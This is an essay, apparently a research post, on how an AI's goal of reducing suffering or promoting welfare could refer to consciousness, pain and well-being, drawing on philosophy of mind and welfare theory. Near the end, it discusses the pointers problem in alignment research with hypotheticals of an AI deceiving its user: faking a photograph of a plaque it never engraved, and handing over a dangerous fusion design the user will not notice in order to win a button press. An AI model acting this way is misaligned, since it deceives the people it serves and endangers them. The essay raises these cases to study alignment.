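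The concepts of pain and nerve activity don't reveal that they refer to the same thing, so it will seem possible to have the nerve activity without the pain even if they are one state. And because thinking about nerve cells doesn't hurt, it seems to leave out the pain itself. Papineau calls the resulting impression that the two are distinct nearly inescapable, but still an illusion. He trusts physicalism over this impression because physics seems to leave no room for non-physical causes, so if pain were not physical, it could never make anyone pull a hand out of a fire.

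This meets Kripke's demand for a different explanation of the impression, but it doesn't explain why this particular nerve activity hurts. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Joseph Levine recast Kripke's argument as an objection about that missing explanation. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, recommends worrying less about it. An explanation can be correct even if the person hearing it doesn't understand any better, as when a four-year-old is told that snowflakes have six sides because of the angle in a water molecule. McKilliam thinks the more pressing problem is that researchers have so little access to other minds that they may never be able to tell which theory of consciousness is right.

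An agent that wants to relieve pain can also act without fully understanding pain, as long as it knows which physical states accompany it. Even if Kripke was right that pain is not identical to any physical state, the agent could look for those states, provided that laws of nature tie each experience to a physical state.

### Consciousness as a natural kind

Bayne and Shea propose, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, to look for consciousness the way doctors looked for the causes of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. When they studied which signs went together, they found one variety that spread in outbreaks and another that took longer to appear, which they later linked to blood transfusions. Different viruses turned out to explain these patterns. Doctors now test for the viruses, and a test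 result can overrule the original signs.

To apply this to consciousness, researchers would begin with many possible marks of it, such as being able to report a stimulus, and find out which ones come and go together. Suppose they flash pictures at healthy volunteers, sometimes too briefly for anyone to notice, and then at a patient who can't speak or move after a brain injury. The results might look like this:

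| Possible mark | Picture that volunteers see | Picture that volunteers miss | Picture shown to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the picture | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Remembers it an hour later | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Learns that it predicts a loud noise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Activity spreads widely through the brain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pupils react | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The volunteers' pupils react whether or not they see anything, so that mark can't show whether someone sees the picture. The other four marks occur together, which suggests that something produces them all. The patient shows both of the marks that researchers can check, which is some evidence that the patient sees the picture. Bayne and Shea cite experiments suggesting that awareness helps people learn this kind of prediction, though other experiments suggest the opposite. The next step would be to find the mechanism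 that produces the four marks and look for it directly in the patient.

The natural-kind approach allows a new test to show that people's reports are wrong, which couldn't happen if researchers judged each test by how well it matched those reports. It also doesn't require them to settle on a theory of consciousness in advance. In *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science*, McKilliam (2024) argues that demanding a theory first gets the order wrong. A theory that implies octopuses are conscious is hard to test if nobody knows whether they are. McKilliam proposes reasoning from clear cases to the kind that best explains them.

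Davoody Beni (2026) objects in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning* that nobody can pick the best explanation without relying on some theory. That seems right, but it weakens the argument only a little, because the doctors who looked for a hepatitis virus already had a theory about how diseases spread, and that theory helped them.

A bigger worry is that the cases treated as clear might not be. Some volunteers who say they saw nothing may have seen the picture for an instant and forgotten it. The four marks would then go together because they all depend on retaining information, and researchers would have found the hidden nature of retention instead of consciousness. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that disagreements like this could change how many clusters researchers find. Bayne and Shea expect teams with different starting points to converge on the same kind, if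 there is one, but accept that the teams might end up with different kinds, as hepatitis researchers did.

Research on babies shows how this could happen. The philosopher Henry Taylor told Medical Xpress (2024) that a behaviour or brain pattern that always accompanies consciousness in adults would be a good guide to when consciousness begins in babies. Tim Bayne and colleagues used such marks to argue that it begins in the last three months of pregnancy. But *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024), a friendly reply, notes that other marks suggest a much later start. Perhaps some marks of consciousness just develop slowly, or perhaps two things that occur together in adults begin at different ages, but nurses have to decide whether a newborn needs pain relief before anyone knows which explanation is right.

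Peter Carruthers raises the more basic objection that people use "water" for whatever underlies the stuff in lakes, but use words for experiences to refer to the felt qualities themselves. Bayne and Shea answer that a felt quality could itself be a natural kind, even if the people who talk about it don't have kinds in mind. This is plausible, but then speakers' intentions, which help determine which of many kinds "water" refers to, may not do the same for "pain".

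### The silicon doppelganger

Papineau thinks research on human beings will always leave too many candidates for what "pain" refers to. Suppose a physical property, P, is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. P produces a pattern, S, of causes and effects in the brain, and S fits the reports equally well. In the terms used for water, P is the realiser and S is a detailed version of the role.

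To separate P and S, Papineau imagines a doppelganger with silicon parts that has S but not P. If you prick it with a pin, it will say "I am in pain" whether pain is P or S, because S controls what it says. Its answer therefore doesn't show which of the two pain is, and neither does the answer of a human patient whose pain circuits surgeons have replaced with silicon.

Papineau says we can trust other people's reports because those people share both P and S with us. He concludes that if the nerve mechanisms of pain differed between men and women but performed the same computation, women could trust each other's reports of pain but not men's. I doubt many doctors would withhold anaesthetics from men for that reason. In practice, people seem to care about something closer to S.

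According to Papineau, there is no hidden fact about whether the doppelganger is in pain, and the word "pain" is too vague to settle it. He compares this to an Arctic people whose word for whale oil predates a petroleum product that looks and works just the same. Nothing in how they had used the word determined whether it covered the new product. He says the same about the word "conscious". The doppelganger's own state feels however it feels, and the vagueness is only in whether that state is similar enough to human experience for our words to apply.

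Many people find this very hard to accept. Parfit thought "Will that person be me?" could be an empty question, but found it incredible that "Is this creature unconscious or in great pain?" could be. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI Mimics and AI Children* that when people consider examples of conscious experience, one obvious property stands out as the one they share. Papineau answers that people can't help imagining pain as something beyond P and S, which makes it seem that the doppelganger must either have it or lack it. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) finds several problems with Papineau's argument and concludes that it fails.

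Natural-kind reasoning may offer a way to choose between P and S. If surgeons replaced nerve cells one by one with silicon and all the marks of consciousness remained, S would explain the marks better than P, which would be only one way of producing S. But this reasoning works only if one level of description explains the marks better than all the others.

### Alien minds

Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, doubts that there is such a level of description. A very general description of how a brain works applies to more creatures, while a detailed one explains more about each of them. Lee sees no reason to expect that there is a correct way to weigh these advantages against each other, or that one level will be clearly better overall.

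Lee's main claim is that if consciousness is a complex physical or functional property, it probably isn't uniquely important. Suppose that human consciousness depends on nerve cells firing in step 40 times a second, which combines information from different parts of the brain. Suppose also that aliens with no nerve cells combine information by some other process, and that they therefore aren't conscious. Their process could still do as much for them as consciousness does for us. Lee calls such creatures quasi-conscious. A scientist who knew everything about how both species worked, but had no experiences of its own, might see nothing special about our process.

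The argument also applies to small differences. Suppose lobsters only just count as conscious, and another community uses a slightly narrower concept that excludes them. Both communities agree that it is wrong to boil a conscious animal alive, so only the other community boils lobsters. On Lee's view, and contrary to common sense, that community may have missed nothing important about lobsters, because the property it calls "consciousness" could be just as significant as the one we call "consciousness".

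On Papineau's view, there may be no answer to whether the aliens are conscious, while on Lee's, there may be an answer that doesn't tell the agent what it needs to know.

Lee's conclusion depends on consciousness being a complex physical or functional property, so anyone persuaded by Kripke can reject it. Lee also argues mainly about which properties matter for describing and explaining the world, and leaves their moral importance for later. It doesn't follow that boiling lobsters is harmless. If several properties are equally significant, that could just as well be a reason to care about all of them, and to care about the aliens too.

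### Is pain one thing?

The philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that even human pains are too varied to form a kind that is useful to science. A burn, a migraine and an ache in an amputated leg each result from many mechanisms, in combinations that differ from case to case, so a fact about one pain is a poor guide to the next. Corns doesn't conclude that pain is unreal. People can keep the word for everyday purposes, as they keep "weed", even if scientists need other categories.

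Papineau gives the example of patients on morphine who report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. In most pains, the sensation and the distress occur together, so people learn "pain" from samples that contain both. An agent that took "pain" to refer to the sensation would keep treating these patients even though they were content, while one that took it to refer to the distress would not.

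For an agent whose goal is to reduce suffering, distress is plainly the better target, and it could be a kind even if pain is not. But researchers would have to show that separately, because distress also accompanies grief, nausea and fear, and these may have no more in common than pains do. (Whether pleasure is any more uniform matters for welfare.)

### What if conscious experience is an illusion?

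Illusionists hold that conscious experience, as people conceive it, does not exist. On this view, the brain misrepresents some of its own states as having private, indescribable qualities. People with kidney stones still scream and beg for help, but nothing in them has the quality they seem to notice.

François Kammerer, an illusionist, asks how illusionism affects the value we place on suffering. Most people think suffering is bad because of how it feels. If nothing really has that feel, then the feel can't be what makes a kidney stone bad for anyone.

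An illusionist can answer that suffering is a real state that people misdescribe, and that this state is what matters. But they also need to explain why it matters. The states that people mistake for conscious experience are united by that mistake, which is a strange reason to care about them. A more convincing reason is that suffering takes over someone's attention, defeats their plans and makes them desperate for it to stop. An illusionist who gives this reason values the role a state plays rather than the state itself.

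Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, argue that illusionists and ordinary physicalists disagree only about a word. Both camps believe that people are entirely physical. Astronomers kept the word "star" after they stopped believing in the celestial spheres, although everyone had thought stars were fixed to the spheres. Physicists dropped the word "caloric" when they found that heat isn't a fluid. Brown and Papineau think scientists could have made the opposite choice in each case, because nobody had needed to decide whether the false belief was part of the word's meaning. They think the same is true of "conscious" and the belief that experience isn't physical.

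They recommend asking the important questions without the disputed word. People who disagree about whether free will exists can still discuss whether to punish someone whose choices obeyed the laws of physics. Likewise, people can ask whether it is bad to be in the state a kidney stone causes without first agreeing to call that state conscious. I think this is the best reply to Kammerer. It is close to Johnston's reply to Parfit, since most concern about kidney stones doesn't come from a theory of what experience is. As Papineau points out, a physicalist doesn't deny that being in pain feels like something, or that it matters to the person who has it.

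The reply won't satisfy everyone. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025), Andrew Lee argues that consciousness is what makes something capable of having welfare. In *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022), he also denies that favouring conscious beings is a prejudice like favouring one's own species. Some animals clearly have interests, but there is no clear case of something without consciousness that has them. If Lee is right and strict illusionism is true, nothing can go well or badly for anyone. That seems a better reason to doubt one of these theories than to stop treating pain.

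Suppose an agent's designers had defined suffering as "states with a private, indescribable quality". If the agent became an illusionist and decided that no such states exist, it would conclude that its goal of ending suffering had already been achieved. A goal tied to samples of suffering, such as the pain of kidney stones and burns, would still apply after the change, just as the order for Priestley's gas did.

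### Animals and machines

Suppose an agent has the goal of reducing suffering, and all its samples of suffering come from humans. How it should extend the goal depends on which of these views is right.

| View | Animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is a natural kind (Bayne and Shea) | Look for the mechanism behind the human marks, and expect some borderline cases | Look for the same mechanism if it is a way of processing information. If it belongs only to living things, the method leaves the question open |
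| "Conscious" is vague (Papineau) | Protect animals that count on every reading, and consult people about the others | Don't expect to discover whether a silicon copy of a person is conscious, because people have to decide |
| Other properties may matter as much (Geoffrey Lee) | Find out what an animal has, even if it isn't consciousness | Don't dismiss a system just because it isn't conscious |
| Pain is too varied to be a scientific kind (Corns) | Study injury, fear and other harms separately | Don't rely on a single detector for pain |
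| Conscious experience is an illusion (Kammerer) | Say what makes human suffering bad without mentioning its special feel, then look for that | Do the same, which could include machines |

Even if the word "conscious" is vague, it needn't be vague for every animal. Brown and Papineau suggest that cats may count as conscious however people make the word more precise, though shrimps may not. By Field's rule for Newton's "mass", it would then simply be true that cats are conscious.

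Jonathan Birch's *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* explores how many animals the vagueness could affect. "Conscious" might refer to a neural property that mammals have, or to a more abstract one that many other animals also have. If an animal has only the abstract property, there may be no fact about whether it has the moral status that goes with consciousness.

An agent could sometimes satisfy both readings at once, as with the cargo and the two kinds of mass. If a restaurant can stun its lobsters at little cost before cooking them, it should do so. Insects are a harder case, because a farmer who protected every insect that might count as feeling pain could lose the crop. People would have to decide how much weight to give the insects, and examining insects in more detail wouldn't settle that.

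### Can the method be used on AI?

Several recent papers address whether natural-kind reasoning can apply to AI systems. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, a preprint, argues that researchers have developed the science of consciousness almost entirely by studying humans, and that evidence that generalises from one human to another doesn't necessarily generalise beyond humans.

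Suppose that 90% of people in severe pain say so, and that 1% of people who aren't in severe pain say the same. An observer who starts out thinking it 50% likely that someone is in severe pain should raise that to about 99% on hearing them say so. Now suppose that engineers have trained a chatbot to write what a person in pain would write. It will say "this hurts" equally often whether or not it feels anything, so its words aren't evidence of pain, and an observer who starts at 50% should stay there.

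Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, use this difference to treat aliens and robots differently. If we met aliens that behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be the ones with experiences. That assumption doesn't apply to a machine that people designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. The argument shows only that such a machine's behaviour is a poor reason to think it feels something, so the machine could still be conscious.

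The argument also does not depend on what the machine is made of. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that consciousness can arise in many kinds of material. Critics of earlier arguments of this sort have replied that humanlike experience may need human biology. Pober and Schwitzgebel think this objection misses the point, because an alien or a future AI could have experiences very unlike ours. If so, an agent that looked only for human pain could overlook a machine that suffered in some other way.

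*Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, by Niccolò Negro, Liad Mudrik and a co-author, asks what kind of argument could justify calling such a system conscious. It recommends combining two kinds, since neither is enough by itself. One argues from the system's resemblance to humans, but a system can resemble us in ways that have nothing to do with consciousness. The other argues that consciousness would explain what the system does, but something else might explain it too. The paper accepts that current science limits what these arguments can establish.

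Bayne and Shea give the example of nitrogen, which people had long encountered only as a gas. Once chemists understood its nature, they could see that it was a gas only because of the usual temperatures and pressures, and that it could also be a liquid. Similarly, if researchers knew why the marks of consciousness occur together in humans, they might be able to work out which marks depend on having a human brain and which to expect in a conscious machine.

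Until then, estimates will be rough. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. Such a figure makes sense if consciousness is a kind that future systems will either have or lack. If Papineau is right, the word "conscious" may have no settled application to some of those systems, and there would then be no fact about whether they are conscious to assign a probability to.

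Researchers could at least make behaviour more informative by training a system on text that contains no descriptions of feelings. They could then check whether it still behaves as if some of its states were bad for it, for example by giving up rewards to avoid them. It couldn't have copied such behaviour directly from people's accounts of pain. But the researchers would also have to check that they hadn't rewarded the behaviour by accident, and that the mechanism producing it resembled the one that produces the same behaviour in people.

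## Does the comparison hold for welfare?

Relieving pain is only part of making a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes welfare as how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Hedonists say it is pleasure minus suffering, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

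Suppose Richard and Anthony have exactly the same pleasant experiences. Anthony has a real career and real friends, while Richard floats in a tank and a machine feeds the experiences into his brain. (The machine comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick.) Hedonists have to say that both lives are going equally well. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), most people dislike the idea of the machine, mainly because they want to do things and not just seem to do them.

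Philosophers who disagree about Richard already have all the facts, so scanning his brain wouldn't settle their disagreement the way experiments could settle what water was when its chemical formula was unknown.

*Against contextualism about prudential discourse* (Fletcher 2019) still offers defenders of the comparison some encouragement. Fletcher points out that people mostly agree about which lives are going well but disagree about why. People were in much the same position with water before chemists analysed it.

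### Bishop's network

The philosopher Michael Bishop has made the best attempt to say what the samples of welfare have in common, most fully in his book *The Good Life* (2015). *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (Bishop 2012) describes a woman called Felicity who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a satisfying job. Bishop thinks nobody needs to choose which of these makes her life go well, as most theories try to do, because they are causally connected. Felicity's optimism helps her succeed at work, and her success makes her more optimistic. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and generous, which makes her a better friend.

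Bishop calls this a positive causal network, a set of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes that keep each other going. To have well-being is to be in such a network. The more robust the network, the better the person's life is going, and a network is robust if it can last a long time in a wide range of circumstances.

The evidence comes from psychology. In experiments, people in a good mood were more likely to start a conversation with a stranger and gave higher ratings to the job candidates they interviewed. Another study found that sociable people reported more good feelings and more satisfaction with life ten years later. In *A Fine Mess*, a blog post about the book, Bishop proposes that psychologists who study well-being have been studying these networks all along. A neurophysiologist objected in the comments that in many of their studies, psychologists only compare, for example,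 how much a new friend and a new job raise satisfaction, without assuming any feedback loop. Bishop replied that such correlations are still evidence about how the networks are built.

The theory takes its idea of a kind from Boyd's property clusters, so no single feeling or success is essential. If Joy has a strong network and loses one link at a time, at some stage there will be no fact about whether she still has a network. The remaining pieces, which Bishop calls fragments, can still make her life better. Fragments also explain how an evening with a silent comedy can be good for George, who is otherwise miserable. What counts as a fragment depends on the person. Arthur, a misanthrope, couldn't thrive in any friendship, so having a friend would not in itself be good for him. An agent that followed Bishop's theory would therefore not assume that what is good for Felicity is good for everyone.

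Bishop's method is also close to Putnam's account of water. He assumes that "well-being" names a real condition that people describe imperfectly, and that scientists can correct their descriptions. He accepts that the term could turn out to name nothing real, as "caloric" did.

Daniel Haybron's review of Bishop's *The Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews spells out the comparison. If human lives generally hold together in self-sustaining patterns, and the people we judge to be thriving are in positive ones, then "well-being" seems to name a natural kind. But Haybron notes that Bishop claims this much unity only for lives that are going very well, and perhaps for those going very badly. Many people do well at work while their home life suffers. The more lives are like that, the less natural it is to identify welfare with positive patterns of this kind.

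### When a stable network is bad for someone

Depression can sustain itself too. Low mood keeps someone at home, and isolation makes the mood worse. Causal structure alone therefore doesn't show which networks are good for people, and Bishop needs a further test. In his 2012 paper, a network is positive if it contains relatively many states that feel good, lead to good feelings, or have the approval of the person or their culture.

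The last part of this test is a problem because it could count an arrangement as positive even if the person in it hates it. Imagine a society that prizes obedience in wives. A woman's obedience wins her neighbours' approval, their approval keeps her marriage stable, and the marriage leaves her no time to meet anyone who might encourage her to leave. This could last for decades, and it could pass the test because her culture values every part of it. Bishop's later summary in *Feelin’ Groovy* is stricter, because it requires states that the person mostly finds pleasant or valuable. That excludes this woman, but not one whose parents taught her to value obedience for its own sake.

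Robustness also causes problems. If a father's cheerfulness, work and friendships all carried on undisturbed after his daughter died, his network would count as more robust than that of a father who grieved for years. But it is hard to believe his life was going better for that reason. An AI that aimed for robust networks might try to make people less vulnerable to grief by making them less attached to each other.

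Bishop considers a similar objection about Sue, who has strong relationships, a successful career and fulfilling projects, all supporting each other. A hedonist can add to the example that she is miserable, and an Aristotelian can add that she is wicked. Bishop replies that a theory can survive a few counterintuitive results if it explains the science and most of our other judgements better than its rivals do. That is a reasonable way to choose a theory in psychology. But an agent that acted on the theory would keep Sue in her network even though her misery is a good reason not to.

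Haybron asks why anyone should care about these networks just because they explain what psychologists have found. He suggests that Bishop could answer that people already care about them, since otherwise "well-being" wouldn't refer to them. But this assumes what it needs to prove, because people could use a word for a whole network while caring about only part of it. A network counts as positive mostly because of how people feel about its parts and what they value, whereas H2O is the nature of water regardless of what people feel or value.

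Those feelings may also have less of a hidden nature than the theory requires. Bishop treats feeling good as too basic to define. If pleasure is as varied as Corns thinks pain is, hedonists and Bishop both rely on something that isn't a single kind.

### Is there one concept of welfare?

Bishop assumes that everyone who talks about well-being is talking about the same thing. Alexandrova, in *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, argues that they aren't. On this view, called contextualism, the meaning of "well-being" depends partly on who is asking, about whom and for what purpose.

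Fletcher quotes Alexandrova's main example. Masha, who is heavily pregnant, slips on ice, and a passer-by asks how she is doing. She isn't in much pain and can get home, so the passer-by concludes that she is doing well. A close friend who asks the same question wants to know whether Masha is depressed and whether her hopes are being fulfilled, and concludes that she is doing badly. A social worker checks that she has money and people to rely on, and concludes that she is doing well. Nothing in Masha's life has changed between these conversations. The meaning of "well-being" also varies between sciences. Development economists use it for a minimal quality of life, while researchers who study children use it for things like schooling, healthcare and parental love.

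Fletcher replies that all these people are talking about different aspects of one thing, or about ways of getting it. If the passer-by and the friend meant different things, the friend should be able to answer "Masha is doing OK" with "Yes, and Masha is not doing OK", but that would sound odd. The friend would say "No, she isn't", and the passer-by would then claim only that she is all right physically. Fletcher compares the social worker to an electrician who checks a flat's wiring and reports that the flat is safe. If someone pointed out an unguarded balcony, the electrician would explain that the report covered only the wiring.

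This is a good reply about what the word means, and it allows for a single hidden nature. It is less helpful to an agent, because the agent would still need to know how much each aspect counts. An AI working for the social worker might take "well-being" to mean money and support. It would then make the electrician's mistake if it told Masha's friend not to worry.

Stephen Campbell doubts that even philosophers share a single concept of well-being, because they expect incompatible things of it. As Fletcher explains the argument, people think a reward has to be something its recipient cares about, which ties welfare to a person's attitudes. But they can also pity a neighbour for being a liar even when the neighbour is proud of it. In doing so, they treat honesty as part of a good life, whereas philosophers who try to persuade an egoist to be moral usually assume that it isn't.

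Fletcher answers that honesty could be good for the liar to some extent without being in the liar's best interests overall. He then considers a harder conflict, using two cases:

- Delphine believes she has a loving marriage. Her husband is an undercover police officer who feels nothing for her, and she never finds out.
- Hillary is on a remote expedition. Everything she hoped for at home has come true, but she is sure that it hasn't, and she is very unhappy.

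Delphine's life is going well and Hillary's badly if welfare depends on experience, and the reverse is true if it depends on getting what one wants. Fletcher thinks the conflict is only apparent, because few people believe on reflection that a satisfied desire is good for someone just because it is satisfied. That is plausible about Hillary, but Delphine's case is harder, because many people would say something has gone badly wrong in her life even though her experience is pleasant. If Campbell is right, "welfare" may resemble Newton's "mass", with good experiences and satisfied desires as the two candidates for what it refers to.

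### One theory for every mind?

An agent that learns about welfare from people and then has to help an octopus needs the same theory of welfare to hold for both. In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin (2018) argues that a single theory is true of every being that has welfare. Lin also argues that the great differences in these beings' natures and abilities don't support the opposite view, variabilism, even though they make it seem natural.

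Invariabilism rules out many theories that look plausible when we think only about adults. If welfare consisted in judging one's life to be a success, a mouse would have no welfare, because it can't make that judgement. Anyone who thinks a mouse's life can go well or badly would have to reject the theory for people too. Bishop's theory might still work, since a mouse could have a simple network of warmth, feeding and company, but the theory could hardly appeal to what the mouse's culture values.

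If Lin is right, an agent can learn about the welfare of other minds from human samples, much as a chemist who has analysed water from one lake knows something about the water in the next. If variabilism is true, even a perfect account of human welfare might be wrong for an octopus or an AI. But invariabilism doesn't determine which beings have welfare. Andrew Lee, who ties welfare to consciousness, separates that question from the question of what makes a being better or worse off. The agent also needs to know how general the single theory is. "Pleasure is good for every being that can feel it" won't help much if nobody can tell whether a machine's state counts as pleasure.

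### Can a wicked person be happy?

Psychologists have tested how people use the closely related word "happy". Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe argue in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* that some emotion words refer only to a psychological state, while others also involve a moral judgement. Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues followed this up with a series of experiments in *True Happiness*.

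Participants read about someone, such as a nurse, who usually feels good, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with life. Psychologists generally count such a person as happy. In one version the nurse cares for sick children, and in another she harms them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person was happy. Among 269 people who read one story and accepted its account of the person's feelings, the average was 6.34 for morally good lives and 5.44 for bad ones. Another 184 people read both versions, so they could see that only the morality differed, and their averages were 6.48 and 5.63. Happiness researchers answered much like everyone else.

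A later experiment with 400 people compared moral differences with differences in fortune, such as wealth or a comfortable job. Some participants learned how the person felt, and others had to guess.

| What differed between the lives | Were the person's feelings described? | Good life | Bad life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | No | 5.76 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Fortune | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.29 |
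| Morality | No | 4.65 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Morality | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 | 1.36 |

Poverty seems to lower the happiness ratings because readers assume that poor people feel bad. That gap nearly vanishes once readers know that the person doesn't feel bad, but more than half of the gap linked to morality remains. If "happy" referred only to a psychological state, two people in the same state should get the same rating, just as two glasses of H2O are equally water.

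A defender of the comparison can argue that the gap is an error, and that people are misapplying a word that does refer to a psychological state, perhaps because they are reluctant to credit a bad person with something good. Phillips and colleagues tested this by showing 125 people a short lecture that presented happiness as either good or bad for people. The lecture changed how much participants valued happiness, but not the effect of morality on their ratings. In another experiment, 201 people rated the happiness of either a violent white supremacist or a shallow person who lied to get ahead. The supremacist scored higher, at 5.74 against 5.23, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dislike lowered the ratings. This result also counts against the view that happiness simply requires goodness. Phillips and colleagues suggest that what matters may be something like having a meaningful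 life.

A better explanation for the defender is that readers didn't fully believe the stories. When people who had read both versions explained their ratings, about 48% said that the two characters had different feelings or other mental states, though the stories described these identically. Only about 22% said that morality was directly relevant. Perhaps readers assumed that anyone who enjoys harming children must be disturbed underneath. A test with 203 people is evidence against this explanation. Each rated either whether the person "feels good" or whether the person is happy. Morality made almost no difference to the "feels good" ratings (6.60 and 6.57) but a clear difference to the happiness ratings (6.59 and 5.87). But a disturbed person can still feel good, so the "feels good" question may not have measured what readers had in mind.

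These experiments concern the word "happy", so they are only indirect evidence about welfare. Phillips and colleagues advise psychologists to keep their own definition of happiness, as economists would keep their technical notion of preference even if ordinary people used the word differently. That is sensible for research, but people who ask an AI to make them happy are using the word in its ordinary sense, and the AI shouldn't assume they mean the technical one.

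### A drug that separates the measures

Suppose a health service tells an AI to promote its patients' welfare. For years, the AI has tracked their mood during the day, their overall satisfaction with life and the level of a stress hormone in their blood. The three have always improved together, so it has never mattered which of them was closest to welfare. Then, in a trial of a new drug, users' average mood rises from 6 to 8 out of 10 and their stress hormone falls by 30%, but their satisfaction with life drops from 7 to 5.

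There is a precedent on a smaller scale. Alexandrova recalls that psychologists got different results for how painful colonoscopies were, depending on whether they measured people's feelings from moment to moment or used their later judgements. She concluded that the psychologists weren't really disagreeing about measurement, because they were attending to two different things.

The AI could average mood and satisfaction, but the average is 6.5 both before and after, so it would report that the drug had no effect. The hormone is tempting because it looks most like a chemical formula, but none of the main theories treats a hormone level as good in itself. What the AI should do depends on which view is right:

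| View | What the AI should do about the drug |
|---|---|
| Welfare is pleasure | Recommend it if users' mood stays higher over their whole lives |
| Welfare is getting what one wants | Find out whether people who understood all its effects would want it |
| Welfare is a list of objective goods | Check whether users still have friends, learn things and achieve anything |
| Welfare is a positive causal network (Bishop) | Follow users for years to see whether better moods still lead to friendships and success, and whether these survive bad times |
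| "Welfare" varies with the context (Alexandrova) | Ask who the patient is and what the treatment is for. Mood may matter most for someone who is dying, and satisfaction for a student choosing a career |
| Welfare has several aspects (Fletcher) | Report that one aspect has improved and another has got worse, and don't present either as the whole |
| There are several concepts of welfare (Campbell) | Ask the health service which one it meant |

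Bishop's theory gives the AI the most to investigate, and much of the research would be useful whichever view is right. But the results might not settle which view is right. If users had fewer friends but felt wonderful for fifty years, Bishop and a hedonist could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the drug was good for the users. *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* describes the view that a measure of well-being is valid only if it measures what the one true theory describes. An AI that accepted this view would have to know the true theory before it could use its data, and it couldn't learn from the data which theory was true.

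Letting people choose for themselves may not solve the problem, because the drug may affect the choice. Bishop discusses a test from the philosopher Peter Railton, based on what a fully informed version of a person would want for their actual self. Before taking the drug, a patient who knows all its effects might refuse it because she cares about being satisfied with her life. After a month on it, she might know the same facts but no longer mind being dissatisfied, and ask for more. The AI should therefore ask her before the first dose and again after the drug has worn off, and it shouldn't take her request for more as proof that the drug has been good for her.

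## Can the goal refer to human values themselves?

An AI that promotes welfare needs a theory of welfare, and one that protects persons needs a theory of persons. Some alignment researchers have hoped to avoid needing either theory by aiming the AI at human values themselves. "Human values" would refer to whatever in people does the valuing, and the AI would have to find out what that is, as chemists found out what water is. Whether people care about the role or the realiser is part of what they value, so an AI that discovered their values would also learn whether minds with an unfamiliar brain state count.

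### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described the main difficulty in 2020. An AI might learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One of these worlds might contain a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the person gives low rankings to a few other worlds where news broadcasts show mass graves, the AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.

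The AI should care whether the killings happen, not whether anyone notices. Wentworth models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the things in the person's world model. People infer most of these things, such as trees and other people's feelings, from the colours and shapes they see. So a person can only estimate u(X), and may never learn its true value.

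In one of Wentworth's examples, a customer pays to have a name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the customer values this at 100 and is 95% sure that the engraver did the job, the customer's estimate of the utility is 95. An AI could leave the name off and raise the estimate to 99 with a convincing fake photograph, but the actual utility would be zero.

This suggests that the AI should maximise u(X) itself. But X belongs to the person's world model, and the world may contain nothing that matches it. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy doesn't just want to believe they are, yet if there are no ghosts, there is no fact about their happiness for u to depend on. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is the question of what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model.

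Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested a harder case, in which people justify nearly everything they value by the happiness of ancestors they believe are still watching. On learning that nobody is watching, they could abandon those values, keep them for other reasons, or honour their ancestors in some more abstract sense. Demski concluded that designers shouldn't impose one translation from outside, because how to handle the loss depends on what those people prefer. Wentworth agreed about cases like this, but still expected a general method to find most of the counterparts that do exist. The method would report an error when there was no counterpart, unlike de Blanc's translation.

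### Having a counterpart and pointing to it

The word "ghost" fails to refer because it has no counterpart in the world. "Tree" has one, since anyone who examines a few trees can predict a good deal about the next. But Wentworth distinguishes whether a counterpart exists from whether designers can construct a pointer to it, meaning a way to make the AI's goal depend on that counterpart and nothing else.

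Another researcher objected that a capable AI would learn the counterparts of human concepts from ordinary English. Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to get a button pressed as often as possible. A user promises to press the button if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the user means, including that the generator shouldn't have dangerous side effects. It could still hand over a dangerous design, as long as the user wouldn't spot the danger before pressing the button.

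The objector preferred to call this a separate problem of motivation. After a long conversation, an alien might understand human happiness perfectly and not care about it. Separating understanding from motivation seems clearer than Wentworth's division, especially now that language models usually understand everyday requests. But an AI can understand "pass the butter" partly because there is butter on the table. Wentworth and another researcher, Charlie Steiner, disagree about whether there is anything comparable for "human values" to refer to.

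### Trees, logs and heroin

Steiner once thought the phrase "human values" pointed to a single thing, and he wanted an AI to follow that pointer. He later decided this was a mistake, because people can create a label, even a useful one, that doesn't name any single thing.

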